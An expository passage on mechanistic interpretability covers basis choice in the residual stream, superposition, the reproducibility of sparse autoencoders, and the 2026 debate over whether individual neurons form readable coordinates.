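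Newer models may not have such axes. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, used the training algorithm Muon with two changes to the architecture. The resulting model had an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. Muon updates each hidden weight matrix as a whole, so its steps do not depend on the axes. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 used Muon for pretraining. So training can single out axes in the stream, but they seem to reflect the training algorithm more than anything the model represents.

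### Unique coordinates and readable ones

Biologists face a similar problem with models that predict properties of a sequence, such as how strongly a protein binds to a piece of DNA. A simple model starts with a constant and adds an effect for the letter at each position. Suppose the letters A, C, G and T have the effects 2, 0, 0 and −2 at one position. Subtracting 2 from all four and adding 2 to the constant changes the effects to 0, −2, −2 and −4 but leaves every prediction the same. *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes several conventions, or gauges, for choosing among such equivalent versions. In one, the effects at each position sum to zero. In another, each effect is the change from a reference sequence. The difference between two letters' effects at a position is the same in every gauge, although the individual effects vary.

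A model with no redundancy would avoid the problem, but renaming the letters can then mix its parameters. With an alphabet of three letters, A, B and C, two numbers per position are enough if A has the effect t₁, B has t₂ and C has −t₁ − t₂. Exchanging the names of A and C then changes the first parameter to −t₁ − t₂, a mixture of the old ones. With one parameter per letter, the exchange would just swap two of them. Posfai, McCandlish and Kinney (2025), in *Symmetry, gauge freedoms, and the interpretability of sequence-function relationships*, show that in many models of this kind, each parameter can track its own letter or combination of letters only if the model is redundant. They conjecture that this holds for all nontrivial models of this kind.

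Their proof covers linear models of biological sequences and does not apply to neural networks, but it is still a reason not to assume that good coordinates must be unique. The J-lens has the same trade-off. Giving every token its own direction makes the coordinates readable, but it also means that many combinations of directions describe the same vector.

### Linear readers

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture forces some features into fixed parts of the stream. They assume that layers add to the stream, that all positions share the same parameters, and that attention's value and output matrices and the unembedding act linearly. They call a feature f communicable if several contexts share the same value of it and a linear reader can recover that value. For the unembedding, this means that there is a fixed vector φ such that

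φᵀW_U h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c,

where h(c) is the activation vector and g turns feature values into numbers. Their theorem states that for every communicable feature there is a subspace, the same in all contexts, that contains the part of h(c) relevant to f.

The proof sets w = W_Uᵀφ, which gives w·h(c) = g(f(c)). If two contexts have the same feature value, their vectors h(c) have the same component along w, so they can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. Saurez and colleagues add that a feature with K values needs at most K − 1 dimensions, so a yes-or-no feature needs only one.

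The definition already contains most of the theorem's conclusion, because it supplies a single vector w that works in every context. The theorem does not show that any particular feature is communicable. The definition also allows φ = 0 and a constant g, so it needs the added condition that g assigns different numbers to different feature values. The vector w gives only the direction along which a component reads a feature, which may differ from the direction along which the model writes it. If the activation vector is (f + n, n), where n is unrelated to f, the weights (1, −1) recover f exactly, but changing f moves the vector along (1, 0).

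To test the role of the linear reader, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around as on a clock, so modulo 7, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which wraps around to 3. They replaced the unembedding with an MLP and trained a separate linear probe on the same activation vectors, without the probe affecting the network. The MLP was right about 95 per cent of the time and the probe about 20 per cent. In some runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and in exactly those runs the probe succeeded too.

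The test shows that a network with a nonlinear reader can solve a task without making the answer linearly readable. The MLPs inside an ordinary transformer's layers are also nonlinear readers. In the XOR network, for example, no weighted sum of x and y gives XOR, yet the rest of the network computes it from them. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem may not hold for features that act through nonlinear gating, such as the matching of queries and keys.

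They also looked for fixed directions in existing language models. In Llama 3 8B, they compared each attention head's output for a class name such as "France" with its outputs for descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In 86 to 98 per cent of heads, depending on the dataset, class names were closer to descriptions of their own class than to those of other classes. When they used the class names' directions as a classifier, the best head identified animal classes with 84 per cent accuracy and countries with 83 per cent. These accuracies are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of many heads, but the results suggest that some features have fairly stable directions.

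Linear readers give a reason to prefer linear coordinates, because a curved relabelling of the stream would generally make the readers nonlinear. Normalisation depends on length, so it narrows the choice further, to coordinates that differ by a rotation. But rotation preserves length and keeps the readers linear, so neither restriction singles out a basis.

### One computation in two descriptions

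The choice of coordinates also affects how complicated a computation looks. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) treats a basis as a hypothesis to test by experiment, and shows why using transformers whose computation is known. Erramilli builds them with Tracr, a compiler that turns a program into a transformer and labels the coordinates of its residual stream. Two of the programs detect A followed by B in sequences of A, B and C.

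The full set of labelled coordinates already includes a detector for the pattern, and a weighted sum of these coordinates predicts the result perfectly. Erramilli then kept only the coordinates for the current and previous letters. A weighted sum of those explained about half of the variance. Adding products of pairs made the fit perfect again, and the product selected was the correct one, "previous letter is A" times "current letter is B".

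With three equally likely letters, the pattern occurs at one position in nine, so the detector's variance is 1/9 × 8/9 = 8/81. The best weighted sum adds 1/3 for each condition that holds. Each condition has variance 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, so it contributes (1/3)² × 2/9 = 2/81 to the sum's variance. The two conditions together contribute 4/81, which is half the detector's variance.

Erramilli also checked that the output depends on the detector. Erasing the detector from the final stream vector destroyed the prediction. Rebuilding it from a weighted sum of the letter coordinates brought the share of variance explained back to only about 0.55, while rebuilding it with the product restored that share fully. Because the edit came just before the output, it shows only that the last step uses the detector.

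Erramilli says that only the coordinates differ between the two descriptions. But the smaller set leaves out the detector, and no linear change of coordinates can produce it from the letters. If a and b stand for the two conditions, each 0 or 1, adding the detector means replacing (a, b) with (a, b, ab). This loses no information, since dropping the third entry undoes it, but it does the network's multiplication in advance. If nonlinear changes like this are allowed, a description can look simple because the coordinates already contain the computation. Linear changes can't build in the product this way, because they turn weighted sums only into other weighted sums.

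## Superposition: more features than dimensions

Rotating an activation vector can hide its features from anyone who reads the individual entries, but the inverse rotation recovers them. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so no rotation or other change of basis can give every feature its own coordinate.

### Distributed and superposed codes

In a distributed representation, many neurons together encode each feature. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents one feature along (0.6, 0.8) and another along (−0.8, 0.6). If the features have strengths 2 and 1, the activation vector is (0.4, 2.2). Both neurons respond to both features, so neither activation alone gives the strength of a feature. But the directions are perpendicular, so dot products with them recover 2 and 1, and a rotation that maps the directions onto the axes turns the vector into (2,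 1). Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls this a trivial kind of distributed representation, because rotation leaves the geometry unchanged. If the directions were independent but not perpendicular, a different invertible matrix would recover the strengths.

Olah divides the remaining cases into composition and superposition, using an example from Thorpe (1989). Suppose neurons that are either on or off have to represent four shapes in four colours. A local code uses 16 neurons, one for each coloured shape. A compositional code uses eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represents a green square by turning on the neurons for "green" and "square" together. A dense code uses only four, giving each coloured shape its own pattern of on and off, like a binary number. Olah counts this as maximal superposition. The dense code has no neuron for "green", and usually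 no weighted sum of the neurons picks out green shapes either.

The two strategies compete for the same space. m neurons have 2^m patterns, while n features that can occur in any combination need 2^n, so at most m such features fit. If only one feature is ever active at a time, 2^m of them fit. More than m features can therefore fit only when some combinations seldom or never occur.

### Three directions in a plane

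Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, store three colours in two dimensions by pointing them 120 degrees apart:

red = (1, 0), green = (−1/2, √3/2), blue = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The activation vector is the sum of the three directions, each multiplied by the strength of its colour. A simple way to read back a colour's strength is to take the dot product of the activation vector with that colour's direction and apply ReLU.

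| Strengths (red, green, blue) | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| (1, 0.2, 0) | 0.9, −0.3, −0.6 | 0.9, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one colour is active, the readout for each of the others is −0.5, and ReLU removes this interference. When two colours are active at equal strength, the readout for each is 0.5, so the right colours appear at half their strength. If the second colour is much weaker than the first, it disappears from the output.

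The last row shows a deeper problem that no method of reading can solve. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change the vector. The lists (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) therefore give the same vector, as do a dark red and a medium salmon.

The strengths become unique again if we allow only lists with no negative numbers and at most two active colours. Both conditions are necessary. For example, (0, −1, −1) has only two active colours but gives the same point as (1, 0, 0). Salmon, grey and white need all three colours, so these lists can't represent them.

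Under these conditions, we can recover even the strengths that the table gets wrong. For a vector (h₁, h₂), the exact strength of red is ReLU(h₁ + |h₂|/√3), which gives 1 in each of the first three rows. This formula isn't linear, and one ReLU neuron can't compute it because of the absolute value inside. So the list of strengths can be recovered from the vector only when the list is sparse, and recovering it takes a small extra computation.

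With more dimensions, directions can overlap much less. For n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the largest overlap (the size of the dot product between two of them) is at least

√((n − d)/(d(n − 1))).

For three unit vectors in a plane, the largest absolute dot product between any two is at least 0.5, so the triangle is the best possible arrangement. For a very large number of unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions, this minimum is about 1/64. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study features that are either on or off, and ask when adding a suitable negative constant to the dot products and applying ReLU identifies exactly the active features. If n features in d dimensions switch on at random, suitably spread directions allow on the order of d/log n to be active at once. If the method has to work for every combination of active features, the most evenly spread directions allow only on the order of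 √d. For 4,096 dimensions and a million features, these limits are about 300 and 64, ignoring constant factors.

### How superposition arises in training

Whether a trained network ever uses such an arrangement is an empirical matter. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen themselves. Each feature x_i is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list x into a shorter vector and tries to rebuild it:

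h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The columns W_i of W are the directions of the features. Training minimises the squared errors, each weighted by the feature's importance I_i:

L = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)².

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like

Σ I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ I_j (W_j·W_i)², with i ≠ j in the second sum.

The first sum falls when the network represents a feature, and the second rises when directions overlap. In this linear case, representing more features than there are dimensions is never worthwhile. ReLU changes the balance because it removes negative interference when only one feature is active, as in the first row of the colour table. Features that are active together still interfere, but sparsity makes this rare. If each feature is independently active 1 per cent of the time, a given pair is active together on one input in 10,000.

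Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon. With two features and one dimension, the best solution jumps between dropping one feature and storing both in opposite directions.

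They also trained networks to store 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, and measured what share of a dimension each feature received:

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)²,

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. For each colour in the triangle, this is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The values clustered at a few fractions, such as 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5, which correspond to tetrahedra, triangles, opposite pairs and pentagons. The features had arranged themselves in small groups, with little or no interference between groups.

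Flattening three perpendicular axes, one per feature, along the direction (1, 1, 1) produces the triangle, with the axes 120 degrees apart. The lost direction is the difference between (2, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0). For sparse and equally important features, it is the best direction to lose because all three are rarely active at once.

Features that often occur together behaved differently. When Elhage and colleagues stored two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, and the features in each set always appeared together, each set received ten nearly perpendicular directions. So an ordinary basis would be enough for inputs that use only one set. As with the local maps for single inputs, the drawback is that we can learn little about one kind of text from a basis that works for another.

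These experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition, but not how much of it a language model contains, because nobody knows the true list of its features. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the tidy shapes result partly from the toy setting, and some researchers argue that superposition is the wrong explanation for many real neurons.

### Interference in the map between layers

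A network can also compute with features while they overlap. A ReLU layer can compute the absolute value of a number with two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). At two neurons per feature, 40 neurons can compute the absolute values of 20 features. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were always active, each neuron helped compute the absolute value of only one feature. As the features became sparser, more neurons were shared between several features, and the network computed useful approximations for more than 20 features.

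One known trick is to let two features interfere unequally. Suppose the network should output |a| and |b|. One neuron computes ReLU(2a − b/2), and the output layer multiplies the result by 1/2 for feature a and by 2 for feature b. When a = 1 and b = 0, the output for a is correctly 1, but the output for b is 4 instead of 0. When a = 0 and b = −1, the output for b is correctly 1, and the output for a is only 0.25. Another neuron pushes b's output far below zero whenever a is positive, so the final ReLU sets it to 0. Someone who reads only the first neuron would find a strong connection from a to b that is only a side effect.

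Without interference, a layer's map could look very simple in feature coordinates. In *Circuits Updates* (2025), Anthropic expects a copying attention head to turn the feature X into "say X", and a previous-token head to turn X into "the previous token was X". A matrix with a row for each output feature and a column for each input feature would then be nearly diagonal.

Overlapping directions blur this picture even if the researcher knows every feature. Suppose one layer writes red, green and blue along their three directions, the next layer reads along the same directions, and the network only needs to pass each colour on. The ideal matrix is the identity. The actual one is

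WᵀW, with rows (1, −0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 1, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5, 1).

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the unwanted entries interference weights. They consider defining them either as the difference from the ideal weights or as weights whose removal doesn't make the network worse. In their simplest toy model, the useful weights agreed between two training runs and the interference weights did not. In a more realistic version, the two kinds overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights can't separate them.

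In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) showed the same problem in a one-layer transformer with about 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a sparse substitute, and multiplied the model's matrices together to get a direct weight between every pair of tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million weights in total.

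The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which requires predicting the token "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" goes to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight can only make predictions worse, but it does little harm because other paths through the model outweigh its effect.

Turner and colleagues then removed weights in order of their estimated effect on the output, starting with the smallest. Removing 70 per cent raised the loss, which was roughly 3.3, by only about 0.01. But close to half of a random sample of weights helped the model on average. Even counting only the weights whose benefit was statistically clear would leave tens of millions to interpret, so for now their description of the model is explicit but too long for anyone to read in full. Turner and colleagues suspect that the feature coordinates are the problem,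 since a model can be dense in one set of coordinates and sparse in another.

### Sparse autoencoders

In a real network, researchers also have to find the feature directions in the first place. Elhage and colleagues suggested looking for an overcomplete set after training, and the most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. It has an encoder that turns an activation vector h into a much longer list f, and a decoder that turns f back into an approximation of h:

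f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The entries of f are the autoencoder's latents, and each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent. The activation function σ keeps the latents from being negative and sets most of them to zero. Training on the activation vectors from a large body of text minimises

L = |h − ĥ|² + λS(f),

where S(f) penalises lists that are not sparse and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A common choice for S is the L1 norm, which for nonnegative latents is simply their sum. In the colour example it settles the ambiguity in favour of (1, 0, 0), whose sum is 1, over (2, 1, 1), whose sum is 4. Its side effect is to push the latents below their proper values, so TopK autoencoders instead keep the k largest latents and set the others to zero.

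The colour example also shows why some error can remain even when the decoder has the right directions. Each latent of a ReLU autoencoder is one weighted sum followed by one ReLU, which can't recover the exact strength of red for every allowed mixture of two colours. Real activation vectors may also contain features that the dictionary lacks, or features that aren't directions.

Larger dictionaries help, but slowly. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) trained eight autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, with about 35 to 44 latents active per token.

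| Number of latents | Mean squared error | Share of model performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 0.915 |
| 3,072 | 1.89 | 0.955 |
| 12,288 | 1.46 | 0.971 |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 0.980 |

The last column measures how well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. A value of 1 means it predicts as well as with the real activations, and 0 means it does no better than if they were replaced with zeros. With 128 times as many latents, the error is still about 42 per cent of its original value. The remaining 2 per cent shortfall in the last column comes from replacing the activations at only one layer. A description that replaces them at every layer combines the errors from all the layers.

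The size of the unexplained part is also a poor guide to its importance, as the swaps in Claude's J-space showed.

### Different dictionaries for the same vectors

If sparse autoencoders found the network's own coordinates, those coordinates should eventually stop changing as the dictionary grows, and repeated training runs should find the same ones. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

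One test of completeness inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some duplicated latents already there and made the reconstruction worse, while others improved it, so the smaller dictionary must have lacked something. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 latents has a latent for "make sure", but no latent in the 768-latent dictionary has a similar direction. In all, 657 of the 1,536 latents had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary.

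Some of the duplicates came from one broad latent splitting into several narrower ones. Earlier researchers had found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. Latents can also combine. If a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, a small dictionary can use six latents, with two active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, with only one active. The dictionary has then gone from Thorpe's compositional code back to a local one. Training favours this change because it lowers the sparsity penalty, even if the network itself represents colours and shapes separately.

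To see whether such combinations occur, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. It represented each direction with about four of its 2,304 latents. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

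This is good evidence that many latents aren't atomic. It is weaker evidence about what their parts are, because the second autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variance of the directions. The "Einstein" latent may well carry information that those parts together leave out. Leask and colleagues also studied only two language models and did not test very large dictionaries.

Sparse autoencoders also don't find a unique set of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They paired the latents of two runs and counted a pair as shared if the encoder directions and the decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On an MLP of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, two runs shared only 30 per cent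 of their latents. On Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, they shared 42 per cent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a typical run's latents appeared in no other run, and some of these were easy to interpret.

Earlier results were more reassuring. For example, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that this work used smaller dictionaries and ReLU with an L1 penalty. They found more overlap between the features learned from different seeds with an L1 penalty than with TopK, and less overlap as dictionaries grew. A bigger dictionary reconstructs better but is harder to reproduce, so there is no obvious size at which the coordinates become stable.

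Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply so far in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and estimated how often each latent reappears in the other runs. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of them, and unstable if it does so in at most 5 per cent. They also compared other designs, including JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned cut-off.

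| Type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Removing the unstable latents hurt the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones, a ratio chosen to allow for how rarely the unstable latents are active. Descriptions of unstable latents more often mentioned word fragments or punctuation, while descriptions of stable latents more often mentioned phrases and broader meanings. When the researchers repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable latents mostly disappeared, so they reflect something the model learned in training. An automatic test of how well the latents could be described did not reveal this difference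 between the trained and untrained models, because latents from the untrained model could also score highly.

Gerasimov and colleagues also offer an explanation for the instability. They built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane's position was fairly consistent across runs. Many sets of directions can describe the points of a plane, and the starting values determine which set a run learns.

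In GPT-2, the unstable latents likewise occupied similar subspaces in different runs. But these subspaces had about 60 per cent as many effective dimensions as the whole stream, or more than 450 out of 768. Agreement on such large subspaces doesn't narrow down the coordinates very much. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the crowded plane may not account for every unstable latent in a real model.

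They then pooled latents from many runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and briefly trained an autoencoder starting from them. The result was more stable than an ordinary autoencoder and explained about as much variance. For a small model and a fixed dictionary size, this largely removes the dependence on the random seed. It doesn't answer the objection about dictionary size, because a latent for "blue square" could reappear in every run and still be a combination of "blue" and "square". Barez and colleagues still list splitting, seed instability and identifiability among the problems of sparse autoencoders in late 2026. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task, so the coordinates are partly the researcher's choice.

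## Whether single neurons are already readable coordinates

If a network's own neurons were readable, nobody would need to choose a dictionary. The neurons' axes are the privileged basis of an MLP's hidden layer, and reading a vector along them takes no change of coordinates. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues that most of these axes are readable in modern models. Earlier, at OpenAI, he helped produce some of the best-known evidence for the opposite view.

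### The case against neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. A well-known example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, with the car feature stored across the dog neurons until later neurons recovered it.

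Neurons looked even less readable in language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In the same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron in the much smaller GPT-2, and the team then checked how well the description predicted the neuron's activations. With results like these, many researchers gave up on neurons and turned to sparse autoencoders.

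### Cats, cars and V shapes

Cammarata now thinks that weak tools were part of the problem. To find out what a vision neuron responds to, researchers would adjust an artificial image to maximize the neuron's activation. The training pictures include so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these images, according to 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. Cammarata's team kept the artificial images closer to the activations that real pictures produce, and also looked for whatever suppressed the neuron most. On this evidence, the cat-and-car neuron detects a sharp V shape. Fox faces, flames and the jets of a fireboat activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. Flames have little else in common with cats or cars, and the round objects are a partly independent check, so even a description as loose as "V shape" is less likely to be a lucky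 fit to a few examples.

The team used AI agents to reexamine the car circuit by tracing gradients and switching off neurons. They found that the "dog neurons" respond to any symmetrical object facing the camera and contribute to both the car and dog classifications later in the network. Cammarata adds that no later neuron responds to the combination that was supposed to hide the car. The superposition interpretation requires such a neuron, so the example no longer supports it. He also says he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. Other evidence for superposition, including the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, never relied on this circuit.

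InceptionV1's last layer was known for having almost no readable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to the network's architecture. He retrained the network with improvements that other researchers had since introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small networks, one neuron responds to many kinds of car, while in larger ones separate neurons respond to particular kinds.

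In a more drastic experiment, he cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual connection around it, so everything had to pass through those ten neurons. One of them came to respond to curves and rings in general, where the original network had used ten detectors for different angles. This is only weak evidence against superposition, which was supposed to produce arbitrary mixtures under this sort of pressure. In toy networks, superposition appears when features are rare, and curves are common in photographs. Merging related features that often occur together also makes sense on either account. The networks of different sizes are a better test, because their late layers had to represent rarer things, such as particular kinds of car, with a limited number of neurons.

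高 also reports that sparse autoencoder features respond several times more broadly than the original neurons, and suggests that the features may be artefacts of the autoencoders. That suggestion goes too far, because the stable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 depend on what the model has learned.

### How a neuron comes to respond to several things

Cammarata explains most of the remaining polysemanticity by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's existing responses give rise to new ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". On this account, each new response has a reason that someone could in principle trace, whereas under superposition features share a neuron because they don't interfere, so a researcher learns almost nothing from the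 grouping.

高 retells an example in which a neuron that begins with yellow rapeseed flowers spreads to yellow objects, round objects, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli. A long enough chain can connect almost any two things, so a sceptic could fairly ask what grouping this would rule out. Only training can answer this, because each new response should appear next to one that the neuron already has. Cammarata has watched neurons grow in this way and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. This would make the grouping less arbitrary, but it would not by itself make the neuron a good coordinate. Someone who sees only that the "iy" neuron is active still doesn't know whether the text contains a word with those letters or the phrase "do it yourself".

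### What counts as one job

The Qwen models that Goodfire studied use SwiGLU, so a neuron's activation is a = Swish(g) · u, where g and u are the dot products of the stream vector with two different weight vectors. Because u can be negative, a can be negative too. The neuron then adds a·w to the stream, where w is a fixed vector, so positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions. Cammarata treats the two signs as separate "poles", which may have different functions.

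In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, his team estimated that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and the team does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. They found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. Because the 90 per cent is a share of poles, a neuron whose two poles are both readable can still be a coordinate with two meanings, one for positive values and one for negative. DeepTech深科技 rightly warns against comparing these figures with the 1.7 per cent from 2023, since the models, tools and standards all differ.

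Cammarata puts little weight on the exact numbers, because they depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as a single thing. For example, one neuron's strong activations are about the *Titanic*, but its weak ones include other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Some of its activations seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", which the team's tool missed because it looked only at earlier text. In sets that he inspected more closely, counting strong activations, closer to 97 per cent of poles were not arbitrary mixtures, though he notes that these samples were small.

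In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) try to make the count less subjective. For each text that activates a neuron, they trace which earlier components drove the neuron and which later ones used its output. They then cluster these small circuits into "modes", so two texts on different subjects share a mode if the network handles them in the same way. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons have only one mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

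A neuron's output can be simpler than the range of inputs that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with the J-lens and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A good description of this neuron would therefore be "makes 'John' more likely", plus a list of the contexts in which it fires. That description explains the neuron's effect on the next layers better than it explains why the neuron fired.

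### Sparsity and prediction

Descriptions of the strong activations would be of limited use if the model depended heavily on the weak ones. Tigges and colleagues tested this by zeroing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations on each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many small MLPs and a router sends each token to a few of them. The 92.2 per cent refers to neurons in the chosen experts.

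Random directions in the same space are a natural control, because a pattern they share with neurons is not specific to neurons. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their study of computational roles. A rough baseline for sparsity is easy to calculate. In randomly rotated coordinates, a vector's entries tend to follow a bell curve, and the largest 7.8 per cent of them hold only about 38 per cent of its squared length. Discarding the other 62 per cent would probably hurt the model much more than Tigges and colleagues observed, so the neurons' axes do seem to concentrate what matters to the model's performance.

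They next had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each, which they tested in three ways.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Use the description to tell passages where the neuron fires from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulate the neuron's strong activations from the description, and put them back after removing the neuron | 73% of the repairable damage undone |
| Write new text that should activate the neuron | Stronger activations than any in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

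The last result is impressive, but it doesn't prove that the descriptions are complete. Suppose a neuron has two unrelated jobs, equally common, and the description covers only one. Text written from the description would still activate the neuron very strongly. The same problem affects a test on 200 randomly chosen neurons from Cammarata's essay, as reported by DeepTech深科技. An agent used each description to write examples that should activate the neuron and similar ones that should not. Where the team could evaluate the description, 76 per cent of the examples meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, against 11 per cent of the others. The low second figure shows that the descriptions are not simply too broad, but this test would also fail to detect a second job missing from the description.

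The detection test can reveal a second, undescribed job. If half the passages are random text and the rest are split evenly between the two jobs, a judge who knows only one job mislabels a quarter of all passages and scores 75 per cent. An accuracy of 95 per cent is therefore unlikely if the activations tested include many large, undescribed jobs. But random text is an easy contrast, because a vague description like "American places" would often be enough to pick out passages about Colorado. The simulation is the most demanding of the three because it has to get the activation roughly right at each token, and it still leaves about a quarter of the repairable damage unrepaired.

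All these tests also depend on the texts used. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for trials on patterns that a model has to learn from its prompt, on gibberish, on jailbreaks, and on "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely. This is reasonable because people most need an explanation when a model does something unexpected. A description that works on ordinary web text may fail on these inputs, which would mean the coordinate's meaning had changed without anyone noticing.

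### Many readable parts

By October 2026 the dispute had reached the general press. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the responses to Cammarata's essay that *MIT Technology Review* collected. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a big change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took particular interest in Cammarata's work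 while OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

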